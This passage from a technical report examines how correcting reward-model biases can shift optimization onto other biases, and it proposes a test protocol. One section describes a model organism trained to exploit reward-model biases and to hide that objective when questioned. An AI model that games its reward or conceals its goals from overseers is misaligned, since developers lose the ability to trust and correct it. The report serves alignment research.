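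Penalizing length can strengthen a reward model's bias against hedging, probably because hedging makes answers longer. The hedging phrase in Fein and colleagues' audit is about a dozen tokens long, so the strongest penalty would lower the score of an answer that includes it by almost a full point. The reward model in that audit already favored unhedged answers.

The largest change, however, was the 15-point drop in accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused it. The penalty may have reduced accuracy directly, perhaps by discouraging the policy from writing down relevant facts before it answers. A multiple-choice answer leaves less room for such shortening, which could explain why MMLU scores didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution because an untargeted feature changed and accuracy fell, but their definition doesn't require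 that the change in the feature caused the drop in accuracy.

It is also unclear how much length bias needed correcting. In Fein and colleagues' audit, the same reward model gave verbose math solutions lower scores, so the length penalty may have overcorrected from the start. The experiment is still good evidence that penalizing length can change confidence and accuracy, but weaker evidence about what happens when a developer removes a length bias precisely.

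Sycophancy did not change significantly, even though length and flattery were correlated in the Reddit answers. A correlation between two features in existing answers therefore shows where substitution could occur, but a developer has to optimize a policy to find out whether it does.

### From a penalty to debiasing pairs

The GRPO experiment changed the score with a penalty and did not retrain the reward model, so the claim that debiasing pairs can have the same effect is an inference. The two-feature example supports it because the formula depends only on the final weights, not on how the developer changed them. Even debiasing pairs that reduced the weight on length to zero and changed nothing else would produce the third row of the table.

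Training on preference pairs could penalize hedging less or more than a length penalty does. If the losing responses add only repetition, training is less likely to lower the scores of hedged responses. But fine-tuning can change how the reward model scores features the pairs were not meant to target. For example, if the rewriter tends to add hedges when it pads a response, the losing responses will contain more hedges, and the reward model will learn to score hedging lower.

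The theory only partly covers corrections made by changing training data. Lamparth and colleagues discuss such corrections for DPO, where a developer changes the preference data and trains the policy again. But they formally define a correction as an operation applied to an existing reward, which doesn't describe retraining. They expect their negative result about audits to hold for retraining too, though they don't prove it. Their classification of outcomes still applies, because it only compares the policies before and after the change.

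No published experiment described so far has corrected a reward model with debiasing pairs, optimized a policy against it, and then measured the other biases in the policy's answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs and human votes would be a natural starting point for such an experiment.

### Re-tests of two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two corrections that work on already trained reward models: Huang and colleagues' reward calibration, which subtracts an estimated length effect from the score, and Fein and colleagues' linear correction. They applied both to five reward models and selected answers with best-of-n sampling. Lamparth and Fein worked on both the re-test and the paper that introduced the linear correction, so they were partly checking their own work.

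Calibration easily passed the usual audit, reducing the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all answers to AlpacaEval prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four newer reward models ended up with a negative correlation on AlpacaEval, and for three of them it was stronger than the correlation before calibration. On the math problems in GSM8K, all five models ended up with a positive within-prompt correlation, which was stronger than before for the four newer models.

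Suppose that answers to a simple question average 100 words and a reward of 1, while answers to a complex one average 500 words and a reward of 3. Within each question, length does not affect the reward. The overall trend is 2 points per 400 words, or 0.005 per word. Subtracting it makes the two averages equal, but a 600-word answer to the complex question now scores 0.5 less than an equally good 500-word answer. The correction has created a bias against length among answers to the same question, which are the only answers best-of-n compares. On math problems, the overall trend may run the other way because harder problems need longer solutions and may receive lower rewards. Subtracting that trend would create a bias toward length.

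When answers were selected using calibrated scores, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell below the uncorrected level for two reward models and rose above it for two others. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one model. Two of these declines exceeded the margin of error. The linear correction did better, improving results for four of the five reward models.

These re-tests show that a correction can pass an audit and still fail under optimization. Lamparth and colleagues can't tell whether substitution or overcorrection caused the failures, because they did not measure the other biases in the selected answers. The reversed correlations within prompts make overcorrection a plausible explanation for AlpacaEval.

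### What an audit set cannot settle

An obvious response is to build a better audit set, with more features and more reliable labels. But the theorem by Lamparth and colleagues mentioned earlier shows that more detail can't guarantee a correct verdict. They first sort the outcomes of a correction by what happens to the optimized policy:

| Average true quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | At least one other unwanted feature changed |
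|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The theorem covers any benchmark whose result depends only on the responses in an audit set, with their original and corrected scores, features and true quality. For any such benchmark, there are four reference policies that give the same result, even though the correction leads to success with one, contaminated success with another, harmful substitution with the third and overcorrection with the fourth.

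The proof extends the earlier example to three features. The reward model gives a weight of 1 to length, confidence and quality, people value only quality, and the correction removes the weight on length. The four reference policies differ only in how length is related to the other two features. With β = 1, the shift formula gives these results:

| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
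|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit set are the same in every row, so every benchmark result must be the same too. (The 0.25 in the third row could be any positive number below 0.5.)

The second and third rows are odd because confidence falls, which is welcome if the reward model overrates confidence. The definition still counts it, because it counts any change in an unwanted feature. The theorem doesn't depend on the direction of the change. If the covariance of length and confidence is changed from 0.5 to −0.5, confidence rises by 0.5 in both rows and the rest of the argument stays the same. Anyone who uses these categories should still report the direction of each change, since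 a correction that reduces two biases at once would otherwise be labelled contaminated.

The theorem assumes that the optimizer reaches the exact solution of the standard objective, that the features are distinct, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues concede that the last assumption is doubtful for some pairs of features, because a very short answer can't contain many exclamation marks. The normal distributions and simple weights only make the example easy to calculate.

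The most important condition is that the audit responses don't come from the reference policy. If they do, a developer who knows β can estimate what the optimized policy would write by weighting each response by exp(r/β), as in the exact solution given at the start. This estimate is unreliable if the optimized policy favors responses that the reference policy rarely produces, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

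The result is also less surprising than it may sound, because the outcome depends on the reference policy and an ordinary audit set contains no information about that policy. The theorem shows that misleading cases exist but not how common they are, so an audit could still be a useful guide for the policies developers train in practice.

### Benchmark rank and policy quality

The evidence suggests that benchmarks may not reliably predict policy quality. According to Lamparth and colleagues, RewardBench 2 found that a high score may not carry over to PPO training when the reward model and the policy come from different model lineages. This fits the theorem, in which the same reward model succeeds with one reference policy and fails with another.

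Lamparth and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Wen and colleagues in which scores on fixed responses failed to predict policy outcomes even when the reference policy was the same. In a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy after PPO.

These studies compare different reward models, which may differ in base model, training data and score scale. The audit was also wrong in the calibration re-tests, which compare one reward model before and after a correction. Fewer things vary in that kind of comparison, so a benchmark might predict its outcome better than it would across different models.

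### The evidence that would suffice

A second theorem gives the measurements a developer needs to identify the outcome of optimizing one policy against the original reward model and another against the corrected one. They are the change in average true quality and the change in the average of each unwanted feature that the correction did not target.

This follows almost directly from how Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes. In practice, it is useful as a standard for what to report. Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, for example, evaluate a policy's own answers but don't report whether those answers also became more flattering or more confident.

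Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning:

- In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' linear correction, the evidence comes from the re-tests described above.
- Another 12 evaluated a policy and found an improvement, but did not report enough about other unwanted features to rule out substitution.
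- The remaining 13 did not measure how the correction changed a policy's quality.

None of the 30 provided enough evidence to confirm a success, and none measured how confident the policy's answers were. The 12 positive results may well include clean successes, though, and an improvement in quality is valuable even if another feature changed. The survey mainly shows that nobody has looked for substitution systematically, so its frequency is unknown.

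The standard requires a measure of true quality, which is hard to obtain for advice or opinions. It also relies on averages, which can hide changes that cancel out. If a policy flatters users more on political questions and less on personal ones, its average level of sycophancy may stay the same.

### Exploiting biases outside the training data

Substitution can occur in the two-feature example because the reward model overrates a second feature, even if the policy has no general tendency to seek reward. Training could also give a policy a broader tendency to do whatever it has learned that reward models favor. Correcting the biases it has exploited so far would then give less protection.

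*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that training can produce such a tendency. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw they want to study. This one, released through Anthropic's alignment research blog, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that exploits biases in reward models and hides this.

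1. **Learning about the biases.** The researchers trained the model on artificial documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models. Examples include recommending films, adding a country's population in parentheses and encouraging people to vote.
2. **Learning to exploit them.** They sampled several answers to each prompt and gave each answer a reward based on how many of the biases relevant to the prompt it exploited. They then trained the model with DPO to prefer the two highest-scoring answers over the two lowest-scoring ones. This stage used 46 biases. The researchers held out five others and removed any example in which one of those five was relevant or present.
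3. **Learning to conceal them.** Further DPO training taught the model not to reveal its objective when questioned.

The researchers tested five of the 46 trained biases and all five held-out ones, with 100 prompts for each. DPO made the model exploit both groups of biases more often, and the concealment training did not undo this. Supervised fine-tuning on high-reward answers alone generalized less well to the held-out biases. The researchers also found a feature that was active both when the model exploited several different biases and when it read the documents about them. This suggests that the model had linked the individual habits to a common idea.

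The DPO data left out the held-out biases, but the first-stage documents apparently described them, so they were not new to the model. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can start exploiting biases that its training data only described, but not that it will discover biases nobody has described. The experiment also used no real reward model and did not continue training after correcting a bias.

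The result still matters for developers who correct a reward model in several rounds. Published descriptions of reward-model biases may appear in language models' ordinary training data. When a developer replaces a biased reward model, a policy already trained against it may also keep the behavior it learned. Starting each new round from a policy that predates the biased training would avoid this carryover.

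### A test protocol

The protocol below follows the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues, adapted to reward models that a developer has corrected with new training pairs.

1. **List the features to watch.** The minimum is length, confidence and sycophancy. The list should also include any other feature that the original reward model overrates, because those are the ones that a correction can leave unopposed.
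2. **Choose at least two reference policies** from different model families.
3. **Optimize each policy twice,** once against the original reward model and once against the corrected one. Best-of-n or a short run of reinforcement learning is enough for a first test. Compare the results at the same KL divergence.
4. **Measure every listed feature in the answers,** including those that the correction did not target.
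5. **Measure quality independently.** Avoid a judge that applies the same criteria as the reward model. Questions with known answers help, but they should include free-form answers. In the GRPO experiment, a developer who had checked only MMLU would have missed the 15-point loss on TriviaQA.
6. **Check the reward model within prompts.** Correlations between reward and a feature should come from answers to the same prompt.
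7. **Report the spread of the rewards** on a fixed set of responses before and after the correction, since it affects the strength of optimization.

The developer then has to decide which changes are real. With 1,000 questions per policy and accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin for the difference between two policies is about 4.4 points if the two results are independent, so a loss of 15 points would be obvious but a loss of 3 would not. Checking many features also produces false alarms. With ten independent features and no real change in any of them, the chance that at least one exceeds its 95% margin is 40%. Lamparth and colleagues accept this risk because they consider a missed substitution worse than a false alarm. Repeating the test for any feature that appears to have changed would reduce false alarms with little extra work.

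If quality has fallen, the next step is to try weaker versions of the correction. Lamparth and colleagues do this by subtracting only part of the estimated bias. A reward model trained on new pairs has no single term to reduce, but the developer can average its scores with those of the original model:

partial score = (1 − c) · original score + c · corrected score

The value of c runs from 0 to 1. If some value in between gives a better policy than the original reward model, the correction went in the right direction but was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed information about quality, and the developer needs different preference pairs.

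Another check is to build the correction from two different sources, such as human votes and an LLM judge's choices, and compare the resulting policies. The two corrections may reduce length bias equally well but affect flattery differently.

A clean result rules out substitution only among the features on the list. Automatic searches like the one by Wang and colleagues can add features to the list, but they find biases in a fixed set of responses, so the developer still has to measure each new feature in the answers of both optimized policies.
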